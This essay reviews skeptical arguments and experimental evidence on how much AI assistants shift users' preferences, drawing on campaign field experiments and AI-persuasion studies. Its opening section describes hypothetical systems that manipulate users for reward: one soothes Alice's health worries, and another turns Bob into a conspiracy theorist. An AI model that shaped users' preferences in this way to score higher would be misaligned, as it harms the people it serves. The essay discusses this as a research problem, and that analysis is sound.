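# Is AI influence on people's preferences weak, or nothing special? The skeptical arguments and the replies

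## What the skeptics dispute, and how influence is measured

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation with a user. AI alignment research tries to make such systems act as people want. Much of this research treats people's preferences as already formed, so developers infer them from ratings or choices and then train a system to satisfy them. In recent years a number of researchers have objected that assistants somewhat change what users want by giving them information and recommendations. If so, "give users what they want" is not a fixed target, because what users want today depends in part on what the assistant told them earlier.

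Some skeptics argue that AI's influence on people's preferences is weak. Others argue that it is nothing special, since friends, newspapers and advertisers have always influenced what people want. Different evidence bears on each claim, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The claim

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the claim. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is already unclear whether the assistant should serve her earlier or later preferences. The problem is worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, because soothing her worries about health may satisfy her more than nagging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an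 outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

The usual mathematical model of such a system, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what happens (preferences, beliefs, moods). Each θ has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

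Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now never wants to see this content, but once converted he would always want to see it. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, showing him the content loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that, so over more than two steps the best policy is to convert him. Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one. They compared eight ways of choosing which version of a person's preferences counts. Each either rewarded influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing.

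In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the broadest version of the claim that AI influences preferences. They write that as AI systems become more capable, personalized and persistent, their role in shaping preferences becomes "unavoidable". Most of the evidence they cite predates AI assistants and comes from psychology and economics. It is good evidence that preferences are malleable in general, but much weaker evidence of how far an assistant moves them. Personalization doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences either. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, a personalized assistant takes the preferences it currently infers as its target, which also assumes they don't change.

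### Weak, or nothing special

Skeptics may call AI influence weak because persuasion moves people only a little, because the effect soon fades, because people resist advice, or because they rarely see the persuasive message. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, relies mostly on the last reason. He accepts that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in studies but denies that this carries over to elections or social media. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that persuading is the easy part, but thinks it is hard to get someone's attention and then shift a view they already hold. Tadepalli's argument is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, yet recommending is a large part of what an assistant does.

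Skeptics who call AI influence "nothing special" can grant that it is large. They argue that we already accept influences of the same kind, and some add that other people form all our wants in the first place. A forum post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, suggests that existing mass persuasion looks weak partly because personal interaction time is scarce, and that friends and partners probably change people's views much more. On this account, an AI companion might have about as much effect as an opinionated and charismatic spouse. The post presents this as a reason to worry, but someone who sees nothing wrong with having an opinionated spouse could find it reassuring.

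A person can think AI influence is weak without thinking it is nothing special, and the reverse. If an assistant nudged a hundred million people toward one brand of detergent and changed the purchase of one in a thousand, its influence on each person would be tiny, but no friend or neighbor has ever influenced people on that scale. An AI companion with as much influence as a spouse would have a large effect, but one that is familiar, at least in kind. Evidence of large effects would therefore refute the claim that AI influence is weak, but not the claim that it is nothing special.

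A skeptic can argue both that AI influence is weak and that it is nothing special, but only by comparing the assistant to something that has little influence, like a leaflet. If friends and partners influence us strongly, and an assistant is like a friend, then the assistant's influence is not weak.

### That influence exists, and that it is large enough to matter

The claim also has two versions. One is only that assistants influence what people want. Small effects do not refute this, and experiments already support it even for the milder things an assistant does. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested informing. People who saw an AI summary on one of four debated topics reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's slant than people who saw none. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested recommending.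 Participants chose an eBook from a real catalog, and persuasion toward sponsored titles shifted which book they picked. They showed no significant drop in how much they valued it, measured by whether they kept the book or took a dollar instead. So, as in Alice's case, a customer's satisfaction is poor evidence that nobody influenced the purchase.

The other version is that the influence is large enough to matter, and small effects might well refute that. In the model with Bob, influence is large enough if the assistant can shift a person's preferences enough to reverse which policy is best, however many points that takes. Suppose the system could only soften Bob's dislike of conspiracy content from −100 to −95. Never showing it to him would then be best by his own preferences both before and after, so "what Bob wants" would still identify a single best policy. Carroll and colleagues assume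 that every cognitive state in their model is reachable. The "weak" skeptic is probably best understood as rejecting that assumption for real people.

Showing that influence exists is therefore not enough to show that the target moves in a way that matters. But a small push can reverse a ranking when someone was close to indifferent, and people are close to indifferent about many things. Kanwal and Tran cite research on a related effect, in which making a choice changes what people prefer afterward, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

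### Belief, attitude, preference and choice

Studies of influence measure different things under similar names. Suppose Dana drives to work. She thinks the bus takes fifty minutes. This is a belief, something she takes to be true and could be wrong about. She rates the city's bus service 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating expresses an attitude, which is how far she favors or opposes something. She says she would rather take the car than the bus, which is a preference, a ranking of one option over another. On Thursday her car is being repaired, so she takes the bus. This is a choice, and it need not match her preference.

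Now an assistant tells Dana that a new express line takes twenty-five minutes. Her belief changes, and she may come to prefer the bus while still rating the bus service at 70. She may also keep driving for weeks out of habit. A researcher who measured only her rating or only her bus trips would conclude that the assistant had no effect.

In one sense the assistant hasn't changed what Dana wants, since she wanted a quick commute all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a partial solution for cases like hers, which is to aim at the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This doesn't cover genuine value change, through drift, an act of will or personal transformation, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A skeptic can fairly say that an assistant that only corrects a mistaken belief leaves those informed preferences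 unchanged. That is harder to argue when the assistant picks which of a hundred true facts about buses Dana hears.

The way researchers ask also affects what they find. Kanwal and Tran note in their review that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Changing attitudes is also different from changing behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to support and sign real petitions. They compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, then eight persuasion strategies. In both comparisons, the effect on support was only weakly correlated with the effect on signatures (0.05 and 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). With so few points, they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still,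 a prompt to pack the conversation with information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, observes that studies before June 2026 typically measured only stated beliefs, not behavior or long-run preferences. The alignment researchers worry about long-run preferences, so most of the evidence bears on their claim indirectly.

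### Units

If support for a policy is 40% in one group and 44% in another, the difference is 4 percentage points, though 44% is 10% higher than 40%. Researchers also use percentage points for a difference between average ratings on a 0–100 scale, but the two measure different things. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on two studies, gives both kinds of figure for the same experiments. Chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and about one US respondent in 25 switched their stated vote. An average shift of four points could come from everybody moving four points, or from four people in a hundred crossing the entire scale while the rest do not move.

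Scales differ from study to study, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 SD. If people mostly agree and the SD is 10, the same shift is 0.5 SD. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports one result both ways. In an audit of 160 US users' own accounts, turning on ChatGPT's memory added 0.12 SD of difference in partisan slant between answers, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Most readers will find "0.12 SD" more impressive than "a tenth of a point". (The audit measured the slant of the answers. Whether the slant moved anybody is another question.)

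The persuasion rate answers a different question: of the people whom a message reached and who did not already agree, what share did it win over? DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of advertising, voting, charity and investment. For an outcome that is either yes or no, the rate in percent is

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

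$y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who adopt the behavior being measured. $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares of each group that the message reached. $y_0$ is the share who would have adopted the behavior with no message, so $1 - y_0$ is the share left to convince.

The formula assumes that the message persuades a fraction $f$ of the unconvinced people it reaches, so the share of yeses in either group is $y_0 + e f (1 - y_0)$. Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's, solving for $f$, and multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. Researchers usually cannot observe $y_0$, so they use $y_C$ instead, which is safe when the message reached almost nobody in the control group or had little effect.

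If support is 40% in a control group that saw no message and 44% in a group where everyone saw it, then $f$ = 100 × 0.04/1 × 1/0.6, or about 6.7%. The message won over about one in fifteen of the people who were not already supporters. The table varies this example and adds cases from DellaVigna and Gentzkow.

| Case | Control | Treatment | Extra share reached | Difference (points) | Persuasion rate |
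|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the treatment group saw the message | 40% | 44% | 100% | 4 | 6.7% |
| Only half of them saw it | 40% | 44% | 50% | 4 | 13.3% |
| Most people already agreed | 80% | 84% | 100% | 4 | 20% |
| Voting reminders by mail (hypothetical) | 80% | 81% | 10% | 1 | 50% |
| Extra clothing catalogs, infrequent buyers | 33.9% | 36.7% | 100% (assumed) | 2.8 | 4.2% |
| Extra clothing catalogs, frequent buyers | 66.8% | 69.1% | 100% (assumed) | 2.3 | 6.9% |

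The catalogs raised purchases by more percentage points among infrequent buyers, but their persuasion rate was higher among frequent buyers, because fewer frequent buyers were left to convince. A skeptic and a believer could therefore cite different, accurate figures from the same experiment.

The persuasion rate has its own problems. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual measure does not, in general, estimate the true rate for any particular group of people. Backlash is another problem. In the 40-to-44 case, the message might have won over 10 of every 60 opponents and put off 6 of every 40 supporters. Support would still end at 44%, but the message would have won over 16.7% of opponents. The term also has more than one meaning. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* uses it for the probability that a participant picked a sponsored product, so figures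 from that study do not belong in the table.

### Experiments

Nearly all of the good evidence comes from randomized experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control group, so that the groups are alike on average and any later difference comes from the treatment or from luck. If the control group does nothing, the treatment's effect may come partly from spending several minutes chatting with a machine, rather than from the argument. An active control group helps separate the two by doing something comparable without the persuasion. In the petition experiments, the control group talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

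Both kinds of control show only whether the AI had an effect, so neither tests the "nothing special" reply. Testing it requires comparing AI with a familiar influence, as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did with champion debaters and professional canvassers. This comparison tests only the part of the reply about the size of AI's influence.

Conversations add another difficulty because no two are the same. According to *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), random assignment identifies the effect of being put in a condition, but identifying the effect of what the two parties ended up talking about requires further assumptions. If a researcher assigns people to a "civil" chatbot, some conversations will turn civil quickly and others may not, and the average effect includes both.

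In a survey experiment, researchers recruit and usually pay participants, show them the message, and ask questions afterward, so nearly everyone assigned to the message sees it. A field experiment delivers the message to people going about their lives, many of whom never notice it, and tends to measure what they do. Field experiments can therefore find far smaller effects. If the message with a 6.7% persuasion rate reached only 2 people in 100, it would raise overall support by 0.08 points instead of 4. This is why Tadepalli and Simon can accept the laboratory results and still call the influence weak.

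Field experiments have their own weakness, which is noise. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe one by Lewis and Reiley on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, in which 64% of the treatment group saw a retailer's advertisements. The treatment group bought 3% more than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advertisements may have had no effect, or they may have raised sales by an amount that mattered to the retailer.

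## The finding that political campaigns persuade very few voters

Political scientists have run dozens of field experiments on election campaigns, and skeptics of AI influence rely heavily on the results. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 49 of these studies in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Researchers call the broader finding "minimal effects", meaning that most campaign and media messages change few people's votes or attitudes. The idea dates from the 1940s, and the researchers who established it also described when it fails.

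### The early studies

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, studied how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election, and published the results as *The People's Choice* in 1944. The archived record, *Erie County Study, 1940* (1984), describes a core panel of about 600 people whom interviewers questioned every month from May to November.

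Joseph Klapper, who worked at Lazarsfeld's research bureau at Columbia University, later drew the early findings together in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957). He reported that constant or reinforced opinions were about ten times as common as conversions in Erie County, and nine times as common in a study of Elmira voters in 1948. These ratios are weaker evidence than they look because neither study had a control group, so we can't tell how many of the constant voters would have drifted to the other side without the campaign, and how many ignored it.

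Klapper argued that people mostly read and listen to what they already agree with, interpret the rest in their own favor, and forget what doesn't fit. They also belong to groups that share their opinions, which makes them reluctant to disagree. But he thought the media were quite effective on new issues, where neither people nor their friends have settled views. He also thought propaganda worked when nobody opposed it, but that it went unopposed only when it promoted views that already had wide approval. He was writing about short campaigns and set aside slow processes, such as the building of religious values, that are closer to what alignment researchers worry about.

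Klapper's 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*, became the standard statement of minimal effects. Papacharissi points out in *Uses and Gratifications* that the book drew attention to indirect and long-term effects rather than dismissing media effects altogether. Klapper (1963) later regretted how researchers had framed the subject, because by repeating that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" they had led the public to think them inconclusive or evasive.

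According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, some critics objected that the findings describe only one Ohio county in 1940. Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, discusses a deeper objection from the sociologist Todd Gitlin, who argued that reinforcement is the media's main power because it slows changes that would otherwise happen. If a system keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, a researcher who looks only for conversions will record no effect. A randomized experiment can detect this effect if it lasts long enough for the control group's views to change.

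### Forty-nine field experiments

By 2015, most reviews of the research held that scholars had overturned the view that campaigns have minimal effects. Kalla and Broockman disagreed, arguing that the evidence against that view came mostly from studies without random assignment, from primaries, or from surveys taken long before election day.

They first collected 40 existing field experiments and similarly credible studies of mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits, flyers, television and online advertising. Where possible, they used the effect on people whom the campaign actually reached, so that people who never answered the door, for example, would not lower the estimate. They then averaged the studies by type of contest and by timing. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

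| Contest and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

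Their best guess from the first row is that contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Experiments that assigned whole precincts, and so did not depend on what voters told a survey, had an average effect of −0.02 points.

Kalla and Broockman call the effects in primaries and ballot measures clear and significant, but the evidence for primaries is weaker than that wording suggests. The confidence interval for primaries includes zero, and the average depends partly on a few very large and imprecise estimates. The evidence for ballot measures is much stronger.

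Face-to-face contact seemed the most likely way to change votes, but the eight existing studies of personal contact near a general election were too noisy to show whether it did. So the two researchers ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO labor federation. Seven were randomized experiments. The other two compared changes in opinion over time between voters whom canvassers reached and voters they did not.

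In the experiments, Working America first invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, which made it harder to connect the survey with a later visit. After identifying the voter at the door, a canvasser used either a persuasive script or a placebo script on another topic. The persuasive script asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they supported, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. The follow-up survey went only to people who had come to the door, so both groups consisted of people a canvasser could reach.

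In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 percentage points in an evenly split race. Combining the new studies with earlier ones on personal contact gave an estimated effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Poor canvassing does not explain why the organization's canvassers failed to change whom people voted for in North Carolina in 2016. They raised turnout there by nearly 2 points, and the same organization had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

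Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two rare circumstances, one of which was when campaigns contacted voters early and the effect was measured immediately. In Ohio, canvassing in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing close to the election had no effect.

In the other circumstance, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and campaigners spent heavily to find voters who would care about it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not realize that the Republican incumbent was not consistently pro-choice. The mail corrected their belief and moved their votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina, canvassers left flyers about the Republican governor's support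 for a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers appeared to increase support for his opponent among Black voters and reduce it among white voters, so the organization dropped many white voters from its lists. The researchers caution that such results may be flukes.

Kalla and Broockman were more optimistic in a later policy brief, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*. They reported that choosing targets by experiment, rather than by polling and intuition, gained 5.6 extra votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. These figures call for caution because the journal article evaluates the retargeted canvassing with comparisons that rest on stronger assumptions than a randomized experiment does. The average effect it found across the presidential and Senate races was indistinguishable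 from zero.

### Advertisements

Most campaign money goes to advertising, on which Kalla and Broockman had little evidence. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people in a nationally representative sample to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them what they thought of the candidates.

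The average advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points. Coppock and his co-authors found little support for many researchers' suspicion that small averages hide large effects on particular people. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside closely contested states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones.

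The estimated spread of the true effects on voting was about 2 points, though, so an unusually good advertisement might have an effect of four or five points, enough to decide many elections. But the data are also compatible with no real variation between advertisements.

Online advertising looks similar. In a field experiment with ads that together appeared more than 1.1 million times, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Effects may be larger in less prominent contests. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports research by Vavreck and two co-authors on television advertising from 2000 to 2018, which found effects that were still small but significantly larger in races below the top of the ticket, such as those for the House.

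### Why so few votes move

One explanation is that voters already know the parties. Most Americans can decide how to vote from the party label on the ballot, and their views on issues now match their party's more than they once did. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also heard most of what the campaign could tell them. A voter who has not retained a fact after weeks of news coverage probably won't learn it from one more mailer.

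The second explanation is that rival campaigns offset each other. In the simple version, each side wins votes and the other side wins them back. Kalla and Broockman draw on a theory with a subtler version, in which many messages work by reminding voters of a consideration, such as the economy, rather than by teaching them anything new. Once voters have heard from both sides, they already have every relevant consideration in mind, so another reminder has no effect.

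The third explanation is that few people pay attention. This surely limits what mail and advertising achieve, but it can't explain the canvassing results, since those voters talked with a canvasser at their own door. It also can't explain the small effects in the 2016 advertising experiments, where 92 to 95% of people assigned to campaign advertisements recalled seeing one. The campaign evidence therefore gives skeptics a reason for doubt beyond the scarce attention that Tadepalli and Simon stress, because most people don't change their vote even when a campaign reaches them.

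### From campaigns to AI

Some skeptics of AI disinformation apply the campaign results directly. In their view, people greatly overestimate how easily others are fooled, and even well-funded, carefully targeted campaigns routinely achieve very little. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Political campaigns are skilled and well funded.
2. They barely move people.
3. AI systems would use the same means of persuasion.
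4. Therefore, AI systems will barely move people.

Political campaigns are clearly well funded, since presidential campaigns and their allies spent billions on persuasion in 2016, but their skill is harder to judge. An experienced organization in North Carolina needed an expensive experiment to learn that its flyer put off white voters. An AI system that talks with millions of people could run such experiments constantly at little cost, so it need not be limited to what campaigns now know about persuasion. But in Philadelphia, the same canvassers moved primary voters by 11 points and general-election voters not at all. The obstacle was therefore probably the type of election, and a more skillful persuader might well face it too.

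The claim that campaigns barely move people holds mainly for choices between a Democrat and a Republican shortly before a general election. On ballot measures, which have no party label, the average effect was 3.23 points. If half of the voters already agreed with the campaign, that is a persuasion rate of about 6.5%, compared with about 0.3% for contact near a general election. The North Carolina canvassers also left a flyer about a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, and it raised support for the endorsed candidate by 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points, though with a wide margin of error.

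Advertising fits the pattern less well. In the 2016 experiments, advertisements raised favorability somewhat more in the general election, when the party label should have blocked their effect, than in the primaries. The difference was not statistically significant, and favorability is easier to change than a vote.

Deep canvassing, a long two-way conversation at the door rather than a short scripted visit, can also change attitudes. Broockman and Kalla found in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that door-to-door conversations lastingly reduced prejudice against transgender people, and they reported further attitude changes from such conversations in 2020. Their 2017 paper cites the 2016 experiment as a counterexample to their own pessimism. These results rule out the general claim that conversation with a stranger cannot change minds on a contested subject, but they do not show that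 long conversations could swing a presidential vote, since the outcome was an attitude toward a group of people.

Most of what people ask an assistant about looks more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. Someone choosing a laptop or a treatment for back pain has no party label to follow and often no firm opinion. Klapper's remark about new issues applies here. (How far findings about political opinions apply to tastes and values is a question in its own right.)

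The weakest premise is that AI uses the same means as campaigns. Mail and advertisements arrive uninvited, deliver one message and cannot answer an objection. A person goes to an assistant with a question, can argue with it, and may return the next day. Skeptics add that propaganda must compete for trust and attention with news outlets that spent years building their reputations. That is a serious obstacle for an anonymous network of bots, but much less of one for an assistant that the person has already chosen to consult.

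Two-way conversation does not by itself invalidate the analogy between AI and campaigns, however. The Working America visits were conversations, adjusted to the issue each voter named, and they still failed to persuade voters near election day. Repetition is a clearer difference. Nearly all of the field experiments measured one contact, while a regular user may consult an assistant hundreds of times. Researchers have also directly tested whether a conversation with an AI persuades better than a leaflet, and those experiments are better evidence than the analogy with campaigns.

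An assistant can also influence people without arguing for anything, by choosing which facts and options to mention. Katz describes research on the media's power to tell people what to think about, a power that often gets past people's defenses because it reaches them as information rather than persuasion. The campaign experiments do not test this kind of influence. Kalla and Broockman explicitly exclude the effects of candidates changing their positions or shaping media coverage.

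The campaign evidence suggests that using AI to talk committed partisans into switching sides in the last weeks before a general election will have little success, unless AI turns out to be far more persuasive than a good canvasser. We can learn little from this evidence about the influence of an assistant that somebody consults every day on matters they have not thought much about.

### When nobody argues the other side

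An old objection to the finding of minimal effects is that opposing campaigns might each move many voters but cancel each other out, so the net effect could be zero even if voters are easy to move. Kalla and Broockman reply that their studies randomized individuals, and an opponent who doesn't know who is in the control group can't respond only to the messages sent to the treatment group. A zero effect in these studies therefore means that one more contact did nothing on top of whatever both sides were already doing.

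Skeptics are right that one more campaign contact persuades very few voters, but one more contact in the middle of a two-sided contest is a special case. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter's chance of backing candidate A equals the share of the messages she has received that favor A. She has received 100 for A and 100 for B, so her chance is 50%. One more message for A raises it to 101/201, or about 50.2%, a change that an ordinary field experiment would not detect. If B's campaign had sent her nothing, her chance would be 100%. Her choice depends entirely on the messages she receives, yet an experiment that adds one message to the 200 would make her look almost impossible to persuade.

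Real voters are not like this, and there is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people have already had too many messages for another to matter. Most voters in the Working America studies had received no other persuasive visit, and campaigns did move people in closely fought ballot measures. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements worked about as well in closely contested states, where people see many more of them, as elsewhere.

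Competition is central to Kalla and Broockman's own explanation. They argue that voters stop responding once they have heard arguments from both sides in the news and made up their minds by party. Early in the campaign, canvassing and mail often did persuade them. So an average effect of zero among rival campaigns does not show that people cannot be persuaded, and the evidence on one-sided persuasion, including Klapper's observation about unopposed propaganda, suggests that they often can be.

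An assistant is often the only adviser present. When Dana asks how to get to work, no car dealer is in the conversation to argue for driving. She may hear other views from friends or from a second assistant with a different slant, which would make the campaign findings more relevant. How often this happens depends on how many sources people keep consulting and whether their assistants lean the same way.

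Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many contacts, each with an effect too small to detect, could together change election results. They suggest testing this by randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to different districts. The equivalent test for AI would be to randomly assign people to different assistants for months and then compare what they want.

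## What experiments show about persuasion by conversational AI

The best test of an assistant's influence would be to assign people to different assistants for months, but the main experiments so far are much shorter. Researchers ask people for their views, have them chat with an AI for about ten minutes, and then ask again. These experiments can't show what a year of daily use does, but they do test one premise of the argument from campaigns, that an AI would persuade by the same means as a campaign and so do no better.

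### A conversation against a written message

The largest set of experiments is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and rated the position again. The positions covered 707 issues, including housing, taxation and immigration. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

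Some participants only read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 points. A conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the written argument moved people 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. So a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a written argument from the same model.

The written argument's effect of six points was also far larger than the effect of mail or visits near a general election in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. But this was a paid survey experiment about policies, not a field experiment about candidates with party labels, so the chatbot's 9 points and the 0.13 points from late campaign contact don't show that AI is seventy times as persuasive. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer.

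Even the comparison within this experiment is imperfect, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes about one minute. A conversation may work better because the AI can answer objections, or because it presents more arguments.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried the harder task of changing people's preferred candidate in a national election. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, then 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. Participants placed themselves on a scale from one candidate at 0 to the other at 100, before and after chatting with an AI that argued for one of the two. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the study,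 *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

People who talked with one candidate's chatbot differed from people who talked with the other's by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, not an AI with no AI. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

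Polskie Radio reports larger American figures of 2.3 points for Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot and 3.9 for Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris one. It says these are about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. But these participants started out on the other side and had the most room to move. The shift across all participants, 1.4 points, is close to the shift of a little over one point in a candidate's favorability that Coppock and colleagues found for a single advertisement in 2016, though the comparison is rough because the two scales differ. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told Scientific American that the American result is "not a huge effect", though he considers it substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

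Skeptics can fairly cite the American result because it fits the campaign research. Voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about, and Americans already knew a great deal about Donald Trump. The study's design explains some of the difference between countries, but probably not much. In Canada and Poland, the chatbot discussed the policy issue that the participant had called most important, while some of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, which persuaded people less. If about half of the American conversations were about personality, the regression in the study's supplement implies a gap of roughly 3.8 points for those about policy, still well short of the 10 points in Canada and Poland.

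Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without strong views on it, chatbots arguing for and against the measure left people 22.7 points apart (95% interval 17.0 to 28.5). The 99 strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward legalization compared with a control group, and the 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. People without strong views also ended up about 9 points apart on whether drugs in general should be legal, but there was no clear difference on cannabis, on which most of them had presumably made up their minds long ago. The samples are small, but the pattern resembles that of the campaign experiments, where persuasion worked much better on ballot measures than on candidates.

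### Crowd workers, canvassers and debate champions

Skeptics once had good evidence that AI is no better at persuasion than people are. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes how Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments with almost 54,000 participants. They found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behavior, and AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. But they published in 2023, so their experiments used older systems than those in the studies reported here.

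The strongest evidence against the skeptical view comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included crowd workers, some of whom had finished in roughly the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

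In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether they were talking with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
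| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top crowd workers from the tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. By that measure, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching, rather than 4.6.

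The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see which of their own conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point in them. It may have helped a little, but the 1.0-point improvement was within the range of chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

The question in the first section was whether influence is large enough to reverse a person's ranking. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of human persuaders. Some people give a different answer when asked a second time, so the 16.5-point gap between AI and human persuaders is more informative than the 48%.

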